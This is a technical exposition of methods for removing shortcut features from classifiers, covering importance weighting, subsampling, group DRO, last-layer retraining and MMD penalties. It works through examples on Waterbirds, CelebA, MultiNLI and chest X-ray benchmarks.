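The model also shows what happens when the training data do not follow P°. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) derives the output of a perfect learner for the same graph, assuming that both X\* and V can be recovered from the input. A perfect learner outputs the true probability of the label given the input in its training data.

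The derivation uses odds, which are the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. By Bayes' rule, and because X\* and V are independent once the label is known,

P(Y=1 | X\*, V) / P(Y=0 | X\*, V) = [P(Y=1 | X\*) / P(Y=0 | X\*)] × [P(V | Y=1) / P(V | Y=0)]

The first bracket contains the ideal predictor's odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the perfect learner = log-odds of the ideal predictor + log [P(V | Y=1) / P(V | Y=0)]

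The added term depends only on the background. If Y=1 denotes waterbirds and the association is 90%, a water background adds log (0.9 / 0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2, and a land background subtracts the same amount. The shift would be smaller if the input showed V only imperfectly.

| Probability of a waterbird from the content alone | Log-odds | Perfect learner, water background | Perfect learner, land background |
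|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.18 | −1.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the bird looks like a landbird, with a 0.18 probability of being a waterbird. The water background raises the log-odds from −1.5 to 0.7, so the learner gives a probability of 0.67 and classifies the bird as a waterbird.

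The learner's output of 0.67 is correct on the training data. Among 1,000 photographs of birds that look like this one, 182 would show waterbirds and 818 landbirds. About 164 of the waterbirds and 82 of the landbirds would be on water, so two thirds of the birds on water would be waterbirds. If the association between bird and background is reversed, about 18 waterbirds and 736 landbirds are on water. Waterbirds then make up only 2% of the birds on water, but the trained learner still outputs 0.67.

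The shift grows with the strength of the association, from about 2.9 at 95% to 4.6 at 99%, and it has no upper limit as the association approaches 100%. The model needs overlap partly because, if one combination never occurs in training, the ratio becomes zero or infinite, and no evidence from an ambiguous bird can outweigh the background.

The form of the shift also suggests a way to cancel it. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) adds the logarithm of each group's estimated share of the data to the network's scores during training. Because the added numbers account for the association, the network's own scores don't need to reflect it. When the two labels are equally common, the difference between their added numbers equals the shortcut term in the formula.

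### The price of stability

Removing a shortcut means dropping the added term. This makes predictions worse on data like the training data, where the term carried real information. How much worse is easy to calculate for the earlier classifier that used only the bird and was right 85% of the time. Suppose the bird's appearance always supports one label with a probability of 0.85, and half the birds are waterbirds. The ideal predictor then uses only the appearance, while a perfect learner trained on the 90% association also uses the background.

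| | Training association | Background unrelated to bird | Association flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Ideal predictor, average loss | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Perfect learner on biased data, accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Perfect learner on biased data, average loss | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.27 |

The perfect learner has the same accuracy as the rule that uses only the background. The bird's appearance moves the log-odds by about 1.7 and the background moves them by 2.2, so when the two conflict, the learner's answer follows the background, and the appearance affects only its confidence. When the background is unrelated to the bird, the learner's average loss is higher than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%.

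Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy only on inputs whose content leaves some doubt about the label. When the content settles the label, its log-odds are so large that adding or subtracting 2.2 makes no practical difference. If a network still uses the shortcut on such inputs, the cause is the training procedure rather than the shortcut term in the formula.

Makar and D'Amour found the expected trade-off in chest X-rays. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then tested on six sets in which this figure ranged from 10% to 95%. A network trained normally had the best AUROC on data like the training data, but its AUROC fell quickly as the association weakened and reversed. A network trained to approximate the ideal predictor did worse on data like the training data and better on the sets that differed most from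 it. Veitch and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used the text of Amazon reviews to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, with the star rating as V.

Correcting for a shortcut does not always make a real network perform worse on data like its training data, because real networks are not perfect learners. In an earlier experiment by Makar and colleagues on the same X-ray collection, the network with ordinary training did worse than the corrected one even on such data, although the ordinary network's results varied widely between runs.

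When the association between V and Y in a particular setting is known, the best predictor for that setting replaces the training ratio with the local value of P(V | Y=1) / P(V | Y=0) rather than dropping the term. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) therefore argues against discarding unstable features altogether. In its example, the shape of a handwritten digit gives the right label 75% of the time, while the digit's colour is more informative but has a different relationship to the label in each setting. A predictor adjusted to that relationship in each setting would do better than one that used shape alone.

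The paper proves that a classifier can learn the new relationship from enough unlabelled examples, using its shape-based predictions as provisional labels. The proof requires shape and colour to be independent given the label, as X\* and V are in the graph of Makar and colleagues.

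## Using auxiliary labels to reweight and balance the training data

A classifier trained on data from P° gains nothing from the shortcut, but developers rarely have such data. If they know V for every training example, they can make a biased dataset resemble P° by weighting the rare groups more heavily in the loss or by discarding examples from the common groups.

### Importance weights

Makar and colleagues multiply the loss on each training example by a weight that depends on its label y and its auxiliary label v:

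u(y,v) = P(y) × P(v) / P(y,v)

The numerator is the group's share of the data under P°, and the denominator is its actual share. Such a ratio is called an importance weight. The table gives the weights for the invented collection of 1,000 birds.

| | Photographs | Share of the collection | Share under P° | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each common group | 450 | 45% | 25% | 0.56 | 250 |
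| Each rare group | 50 | 5% | 25% | 5 | 250 |

The average weighted loss estimates the loss under P°. As before, let R(v, y) be the average loss in a group, which is the same for every distribution in the family. The expected weighted loss on the training distribution is

Σ P(y,v) × u(y,v) × R(v, y) = Σ P(y) × P(v) × R(v, y)

where the sums run over the four groups. The factor P(y,v) cancels, and the right-hand side is the risk under P°. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, minimising the weighted loss would therefore give the ideal predictor.

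The same weights also correct accuracy estimates from biased held-out data. With them, the estimated accuracy of the rule that uses only the background falls from 90% to 50%, which is what the rule scores when background and bird are unrelated.

The formula requires overlap, meaning that every group must contain at least one example. Calculating a weight for an empty group would mean dividing by zero, and there would be no examples to reweight. The formula is also easy to use only when V has a few values. If V has many values or is continuous, each group has too few examples for reliable counts.

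Many studies use the simpler weight 1/P(y,v), which gives every group the same total weight. For the invented collection, this equals u times a constant. The two weights differ on Waterbirds, where 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Both remove the association between bird and background, but 1/P(y,v) also changes the balance of labels, raising waterbirds to 50% of the total weight, while u leaves them at 23%.

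### The cost of large weights

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off for a particular collection. In the weighted collection, misclassifying one common photograph raises the error rate by 0.06 percentage points, while misclassifying one rare photograph raises it by 0.5 points. Half of the estimate depends on only 100 rare photographs, so it varies a lot with which 100 the collection contains.

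The effective sample size is a standard measure of this loss of precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. If losses vary about equally within each group, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average over 360 photographs drawn from P°. Its standard error is 1.7 times that of an average over 1,000 such photographs.

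The effective size shrinks quickly as the association gets stronger. In a collection of 1,000 photographs with the same symmetrical layout, it is 190 when 95% of birds match their background and 40 when 99% do. At 99%, the ten photographs whose birds don't match their background carry half the total weight.

Makar and colleagues proved a related bound, for linear classifiers, on how far the loss under P° can exceed the weighted training loss. One term of the bound grows with the largest weight. Another grows with the square root of the ratio of the average squared weight to the number of examples. The average squared weight for the bird collection is 2.78, so this second term is the same as it would be for 360 unweighted examples.

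The results of Makar and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment were noisy. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. On test data where sex and pneumonia were unrelated, weighting alone raised the average AUROC over five runs from 0.62 to 0.69. The standard error for ordinary training was 0.066, so the gain was only about one standard error. Partly to reduce this variance, Makar and colleagues combine the weights with a penalty that discourages the network from representing the auxiliary label V.

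### Why weights can stop working

Weights can fail because of variance when samples are small, but they can also fail because the network is large. A model too simple to fit all its training examples has to get some wrong, and the weights affect which ones. A large network can get every training example right, so it doesn't face this trade-off.

When an example's margin m is large, its logistic loss is about e^(−m). In the bird collection, a rare photograph has nine times the weight of a common one. Multiplying e^(−m) by 9 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 9, or about 2.2. Once a classifier separates the training data, further training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed difference matters less and less. A linear classifier eventually approaches the same max-margin boundary whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero.

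Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weighting also loses its effect during training in non-linear networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 photographs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings produced about the same proportion of dog labels as no weighting. This was still true when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

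Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading effect mathematically in terms of margins. Weights can still be useful in practice, because training always ends after a finite number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), theory suggests that weights affect finite training both by balancing the two distributions and by changing the margins. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model that developers usually adapt to a new task in three or four passes through the training data. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

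Stopping early is thus one way to preserve the effect of the weights. Another is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the network's squared parameters to the loss and so keeps the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training and doesn't limit the size of the parameters.

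With either remedy, the effect of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty or the number of training steps. The formula for u doesn't determine these settings, so developers have to find suitable values by trial and error.

Byrd and Lipton also removed some examples of one class from the training set. This changed the networks' predictions, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. Their weights depended on the class rather than on a shortcut, but the result suggests that dropping examples could work where weighting fails.

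### Balancing groups by discarding examples

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on shortcuts. In the procedure, called subsampling, the developer keeps all of the smallest group, randomly discards examples from the other groups until they are the same size, and trains a network as usual on what remains.

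Subsampling discards a lot of data. It would keep 200 of the 1,000 photographs in the invented example, fewer than the effective sample size of 360 that weighting gives. It keeps 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, or 56 per group, and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

Despite this, subsampling did slightly better on both datasets than reweighting, which here means drawing training examples so that each group appears equally often. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

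| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average drop without strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 1.5 points |

The differences between reweighting and subsampling are within the variation between runs, but they respond differently to reduced regularisation. Regularisation techniques, such as L2 penalties and early stopping, keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The last column, averaged over four datasets, shows how far each method's best result fell when Idrissi and colleagues used only a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping. Reweighting lost 12 points and subsampling hardly any.

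The max-margin boundary helps explain this because it depends on the positions of the training examples and not their weights, so removing examples can move it but reweighting them cannot. Balancing also removes the advantage of memorising exceptions, since a classifier that uses the background would have to memorise half of the balanced bird dataset instead of 10% of the original.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers another explanation, based on extreme examples. A max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples in each group, and these tend to be more extreme in larger groups. When outliers are common enough, they push the boundary towards the smaller groups. The paper proves that, in this case, making the groups equal in size reduces a linear classifier's worst-group error.

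The gap between reweighting and subsampling is smaller when training stops early. A reweighted network trains on the few rare examples many times before it has trained on all the common ones. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best reweighted network on CelebA had trained on only 44% of the majority examples when training stopped, so reweighting had in effect subsampled them.

Subsampling works less well when the shortcut appears in only a small part of the data. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction, but only about 7% of the pairs contain one. Subsampling to balance the six groups (three labels, each with and without negation) leaves about 4% of the data. Training on this subset gave a worst-group accuracy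 of 68.9%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that the auxiliary label V was more important for choosing among trained networks than for training them. Averaged over four datasets, ordinary training reached 73.5% accuracy in the worst group when they used V to choose the settings and stopping time. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which uses V throughout training, reached 80.5% when they made these choices with V, but only 65.6% when they made them by average accuracy.

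### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Importance weights and subsampling depend only on how common each group is. Some groups are also harder than others, and a rare group can remain badly classified even after it counts as much as the rest. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. It minimises

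max R(v, y)

where the maximum is over the groups. This is the same as minimising the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst component.

Sagawa and colleagues gave a practical algorithm for this in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. The algorithm keeps one weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it draws an example from one of the groups and calculates the loss. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

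Suppose the four bird groups start with weights of 0.25, the loss is 0.1 in the common groups and 1.5 in the rare ones, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same while the algorithm visited each group ten times, the weights would become 0.10 for each common group and 0.40 for each rare one. In practice, the loss on the rare groups falls as the network improves on them, so their weights grow more slowly and other groups can catch up.

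In the causal model described earlier, a perfect solution to this problem would use only the content. Knowing the background can only reduce a perfect learner's loss, so the hardest mixture of groups is one where the background gives no information about the bird. The solution can still differ from the ideal predictor, because the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds in the hardest mixture may differ from those in the training data.

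Large networks cause the same difficulty for group DRO as for fixed weights. If a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, including the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO was then no better than ordinary training on CelebA, as the table of worst-group accuracies shows. Group DRO improved greatly when they used a much stronger L2 penalty than usual or stopped training early.

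| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse because a network that can no longer fit every training example has to make errors somewhere, and minimising the average loss places them in the smallest group. Group DRO shifts these errors away from that group. Regularisation also makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so Group DRO's improvement on rare training images carries over to new ones.

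Group DRO generalizes less well for small groups. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value they found on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the group with 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

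A further comparison, with a wider search for the best settings, tested group DRO against fixed weights that made all groups count equally. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the improvement came from balancing the groups, and group DRO's adaptive weights added a few points.

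Adaptive weights made a larger difference on MultiNLI, where fixed weights reduced worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8% and group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think the fixed weights gave the rare group too much emphasis and the others too little. They proved that some set of fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex (roughly, when it has a single valley), but also gave an example with a non-convex loss where no fixed weights can. The loss of a neural network is generally non-convex.

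### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling and group DRO use V to train the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that using V only to retrain the last layer can be enough. They call this method deep feature reweighting.

The developer first trains a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without using V, and then discards the last layer. Next, the developer takes a smaller, held-out set of examples whose auxiliary labels are known and subsamples it so that its groups are equal in size. The developer runs each remaining example through the network to get its representation, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the representation. This regression becomes the new last layer.

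Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results, so that they used more of the held-out data. They also penalised the sum of the absolute values of the regression's parameters, which pushes many of them to zero, so the classifier doesn't use the corresponding parts of the representation. The strength of this penalty was the only setting they had to tune.

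On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. The next table compares these figures with those from the original papers on group DRO and subsampling.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, with the method | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, with the method |
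|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Subsampling (Idrissi and colleagues) | 85.5% | 89.1% | 79.7% | 85.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |

All three methods score within a few points of each other, but the three teams' results for ordinary training differ by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and more than 30 on CelebA. The teams used the same type of network, so the differences probably come from how they tuned it. A large gain over ordinary training may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues ran group DRO themselves and got 87.1% on Waterbirds, slightly less than with subsampling.

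Last-layer retraining needs far fewer auxiliary labels than the other two methods. Researchers usually use held-out labels only to choose settings, but this method also uses them to train the classifier's last layer, so the held-out set must contain enough examples of the rare groups for both purposes. Delzer and Bender retested this method and group DRO with scarce data and found that having too few of these examples makes the choice of settings unreliable.

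### Content that a network represents but barely uses

A last layer can use only what the representation contains, so the success of a new last layer implies that ordinary training had taught the network to represent the bird, even though the original last layer relied heavily on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different associations between bird and background, and testing them on images of the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

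| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which reached 95.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a photograph were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The perfect learner's log-odds have the same form, with one term for the content and another for the shortcut. If the two terms are separate in a real network, a new last layer can reduce the shortcut term without losing the content term.

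However, these networks had an advantage because they had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. Most of the useful features for classifying the birds thus came from ImageNet. When they started from random parameters instead, the results on Waterbirds were not competitive.

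Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. One half of each image showed a handwritten zero or one, which was the shortcut, and the other half always determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could predict the label from the other half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

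When the digit always matched, the networks got every image in their worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the content when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a more complex image, a photograph of a car or truck. A network can therefore fail to represent the content well if the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the content.

Retraining the last layer has a similar limit with texture. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture rather than shape. When a network's last layer was retrained on images with altered textures, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised that share to 81.4%.

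Izmailov's team then asked whether group DRO improves the representation or only the last layer. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO gave 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method that used group or class weights beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

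The choice of network and its earlier training made a bigger difference. Izmailov and colleagues took a larger network already trained on more photographs, trained it in the ordinary way on each dataset, and then retrained its last layer. It reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The same kind of network reached 94% on Waterbirds when only its last layer was trained on that dataset. The photographs used in the earlier training included many of the same types of bird, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a method helps a network learn the content.

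The representation also contains information about the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues could predict the background from the representation of an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds with more than 91% accuracy, even in the worst group. Last-layer retraining makes the classifier rely less on this information but does not remove it.

### Refinements since 2025

Later researchers found that last-layer retraining can help even if the held-out set has the same imbalance as the training data, and even though the new last layer then sees the same association as the old one. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that pointed to better group balance in the held-out set as the main cause. They had first suspected that held-out examples counteract neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the representations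 of each class gather around a single point. They also showed that two recent methods balance groups indirectly, one by balancing the classes and the other by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original network handles badly.

Other work gives each example its own weight instead of assigning one weight per group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) adjusts these weights to improve performance on the worst group. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one training example's weight would affect the loss on other data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the method generally raised the weights of minority examples and lowered those of majority examples, as group weighting does. But the weights varied widely within the minority groups, and the groups did not end up with equal total weight. Equal balance is therefore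 not always best for worst-group accuracy, and some rare examples are more useful than others.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example by how well it fits a reference distribution. It needs auxiliary labels only for the validation set. Among methods with that requirement, it had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits, and it matched or beat several methods that use auxiliary labels for all the training data. On Waterbirds, it gave fairly high weights to images of birds on their usual background when that background was hard to classify as land or water. Such images are useful because the background gives little information about the bird, but weighting by group gives them the same weight as every other image in a common group.

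The simple methods are still used alongside these refinements. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling changes in where data come from, describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on common benchmarks, quick to train, and free of extra settings to tune. However, the experiments with large networks show that how well reweighting works still depends on when training stops and how strong the regularisation is.

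## Penalising a network for representing the shortcut

Importance weights control how much each training example counts, but they don't directly limit what a network represents. Makar and colleagues combine the weights with a penalty that grows when the network's representations of examples with V=0 differ, as a group, from its representations of examples with V=1. In the bird example, the penalty is high if photographs with water in the background produce systematically different representations from photographs with land.

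The idea follows from the causal graph. Under P°, the content X\* is independent of V, and the ideal predictor uses only X\*. A network can therefore make ideal predictions from a representation whose distribution is the same for both values of V. This is true only under P°, so the weights u apply to the penalty as well as to the loss. Without them, even a representation of nothing but the bird would incur the penalty, because most of the birds on water are waterbirds. Training minimises

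weighted loss + α × MMD²

where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Only the weights and the penalty require V, so the finished classifier works without it.

The penalty also keeps working after a network fits every training example, when weighting the loss has little effect. A network that classifies every training photograph correctly may still represent the background, and it is penalised if it does.

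### Maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose f is a function that turns a representation into a single number. If the representations for V=0 and V=1 have the same distribution, f has the same average in both groups, whatever f is. If the distributions differ, some functions will have different averages. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class can produce:

MMD = max [average of f for V=0 − average of f for V=1]

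*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the maximum is over functions with a norm of at most 1. The norm reflects how large a function's values are and how sharply they change. Without this limit, multiplying f by ten would make the difference ten times as large, so there would be no maximum.

The class of functions comes from a kernel, k(a, b), which measures how similar two representations are. Makar and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function. A common form is e^(−d²/2γ²), where d is the distance between a and b. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. There is no need to search for the best function f, because the squared maximum has an exact formula, given in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021):

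MMD² = average k within V=0 + average k within V=1 − 2 × average k between the groups

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose each representation is a single number, the bandwidth is 1, and there are two photographs with each background.

| Water photographs | Land photographs | Average k within each group | Average k between groups | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
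| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.61 |

In the last row, the groups are so far apart that their similarity is almost zero. Moving the land photographs to 9 and 10 would hardly change the MMD, so the penalty would do little to bring the groups together. A larger bandwidth avoids this problem, but a very wide kernel responds mainly to the difference between the groups' average representations and less to other differences, such as in spread.

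*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) equivalently defines the MMD as the distance between the two groups' average points after the kernel maps each representation to a point in a larger space.

Makar and colleagues estimate the MMD under P° from biased data using weighted averages, in which each pair of examples counts in proportion to the product of their weights u. In the invented collection of 1,000 birds, a pair of rare photographs counts 81 times as much as a pair of common ones.

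### Choosing the settings

The developer has to choose α and the bandwidth. Makar and colleagues tried α values of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million, and bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000. They could not rely on the MMD of the training examples to compare the results, because a network can overfit the penalty by making the two groups look alike in the training data but not in new data.

They therefore chose the settings in two steps. First, they divided the validation data into five parts, calculated the weighted MMD on each, and discarded every model whose average differed significantly from zero (t-test, p < 0.05). Then they chose the best-performing model among the rest. Makar and D'Amour later used the same procedure, choosing the remaining model with the lowest logistic loss.

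The t-test is a rough filter. A model can pass because its MMD is small or because its MMD varies so much across the five parts that the average isn't clearly different from zero. A good model can also fail, because the estimator also compares each example with itself, which makes the estimated MMD² positive on average even when the two distributions are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* gives a version that leaves out these comparisons and is correct on average.

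### A limit on the loss under shift

The loss in use can exceed the weighted training loss because the association between V and the label may change and because the training data are limited. Makar and colleagues prove a bound for each of these effects.

Under the bound for a changed association, if the MMD under P° is at most t, the expected loss on any distribution in the family is less than the loss under P° plus 2t. For example, if the loss under P° is 0.30 and t is 0.02, the loss stays below 0.34 even if the association reverses.

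The proof uses the earlier split of the risk into groups, which shows that the expected loss changes with the association only if, for some label, the average loss differs between the two backgrounds. Because the loss is itself one of the functions f, the MMD limits that difference to at most t.

This argument assumes that the representation determines the true label exactly. It also assumes that the loss, and the loss multiplied by the label, belong to the class of functions over which the MMD takes its maximum. Under the standard definition, both must have norm at most 1, and a larger norm would loosen the bound in proportion.

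The second condition matters because a classifier can have an MMD of zero and still be more accurate on one background than the other. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of birds right on water and 60% right on land, for both kinds of bird, and its representation consists only of its answer. Under P°, with equal numbers of each bird, it answers "waterbird" for half of the photographs on each background, so the MMD is zero. If half of the photographs have each background, its accuracy is 75%, but it would be 90% if all the birds were on water and 60% if all were on land. The bound doesn't apply to this classifier because its answer doesn't always match the true label. With ambiguous photographs or X-rays, the condition can hold only approximately.

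### Less room for overfitting

Makar and colleagues analyse a linear classifier to study the effect of limited data. They divide the input into two parts. The shortcut part lies along the difference between the average input for V=0 and the average input for V=1 under P°. In the bird example, this difference is the average change in a photograph when land replaces water. The content part is everything at right angles to that difference.

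The score is one of the functions f, so an MMD of at most t means that its average differs between backgrounds by at most t. If the backgrounds' average inputs are a distance D apart, the classifier's weights along the shortcut direction therefore have a total length of at most t/D. When t is zero, the classifier ignores the shortcut direction.

This restriction leaves less room for overfitting. A standard way to measure that room is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of classifiers can fit purely random labels. The lower it is, the closer the training loss should be to the loss on new data from the same distribution. Suppose an L2 penalty limits the length of all the weights to A, the content and shortcut parts of an input have lengths of at most C and S, and there are n examples. The complexity is then at most

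L2 penalty alone: A × √(C² + S²) / √n

L2 and MMD penalties: (A × C + t × S / D) / √n

With A = 1, C = 1, S = 3 and D = 2, the numerator is 3.16 for the L2 penalty alone. Adding an MMD penalty with t = 0.1 reduces it to 1.15. Because the bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the L2 penalty alone would need about 7.6 times as many examples to give the same bound. The gain is much smaller when the shortcut takes up little of the input. With S = 0.5, the numerator is 1.12 for the L2 penalty alone, and adding the MMD penalty cannot reduce it below 1.

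These formulas give upper limits, and the second is sometimes looser than the first. In the example with S = 3, the second limit is larger when t is above 1.44, even though adding a restriction can never make a class of classifiers more flexible.

Makar and colleagues' bound for weighted data multiplies the effects of complexity and large weights, so reducing complexity matters more when some groups are rare and have large weights.

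The ideal predictor satisfies the restriction even when t is zero, so the penalty doesn't rule it out. An L2 penalty is less selective because it shrinks all the weights. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that L2 and similar penalties often suppress useful features along with the shortcut.

### Results on Waterbirds

According to this theory, the MMD penalty should help even when V and the label are unrelated in training. Makar and colleagues tested this with their images of gulls and warblers, and also trained networks on data in which 90% of the birds matched their background. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and ran each experiment 20 times, with new combinations of birds and backgrounds each time. They flipped 1% of the labels at random.

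With the 90% association, the full method had the best average AUROC, especially on test data whose association differed most from that in training. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting combined with an L2 penalty did best. Logistic loss and the squared error of the predicted probabilities led to the same conclusions. The full method still depended somewhat on the background.

Makar and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Using the weighted MMD penalty in training gave the largest gain. Choosing the settings in two steps improved results further, mainly by making them more stable when the association changed. A version without any weights gave fairly stable but poor results.

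When background and bird were unrelated in training, the networks with an MMD penalty outperformed the others at every test association, as the theory predicts. But this result depended on the choice of backgrounds. Many of the original water scenes showed only a little water, so the researchers selected 500 clear backgrounds and produced 19,000 variants by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. When they used the full, noisier set of backgrounds, no method was clearly best in the unrelated case, but the full method largely kept its advantage with the 90% association.

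### Results on chest X-rays

The second experiment is the chest X-ray one described earlier, in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training data had pneumonia. Makar and colleagues adapted it from *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), which found that networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. The table shows the average AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets. In the test data for the "shift" column, sex and pneumonia are unrelated.

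| | Shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (weights and MMD penalty) | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Weights alone | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| MMD penalty within each label, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| MMD penalty without weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |

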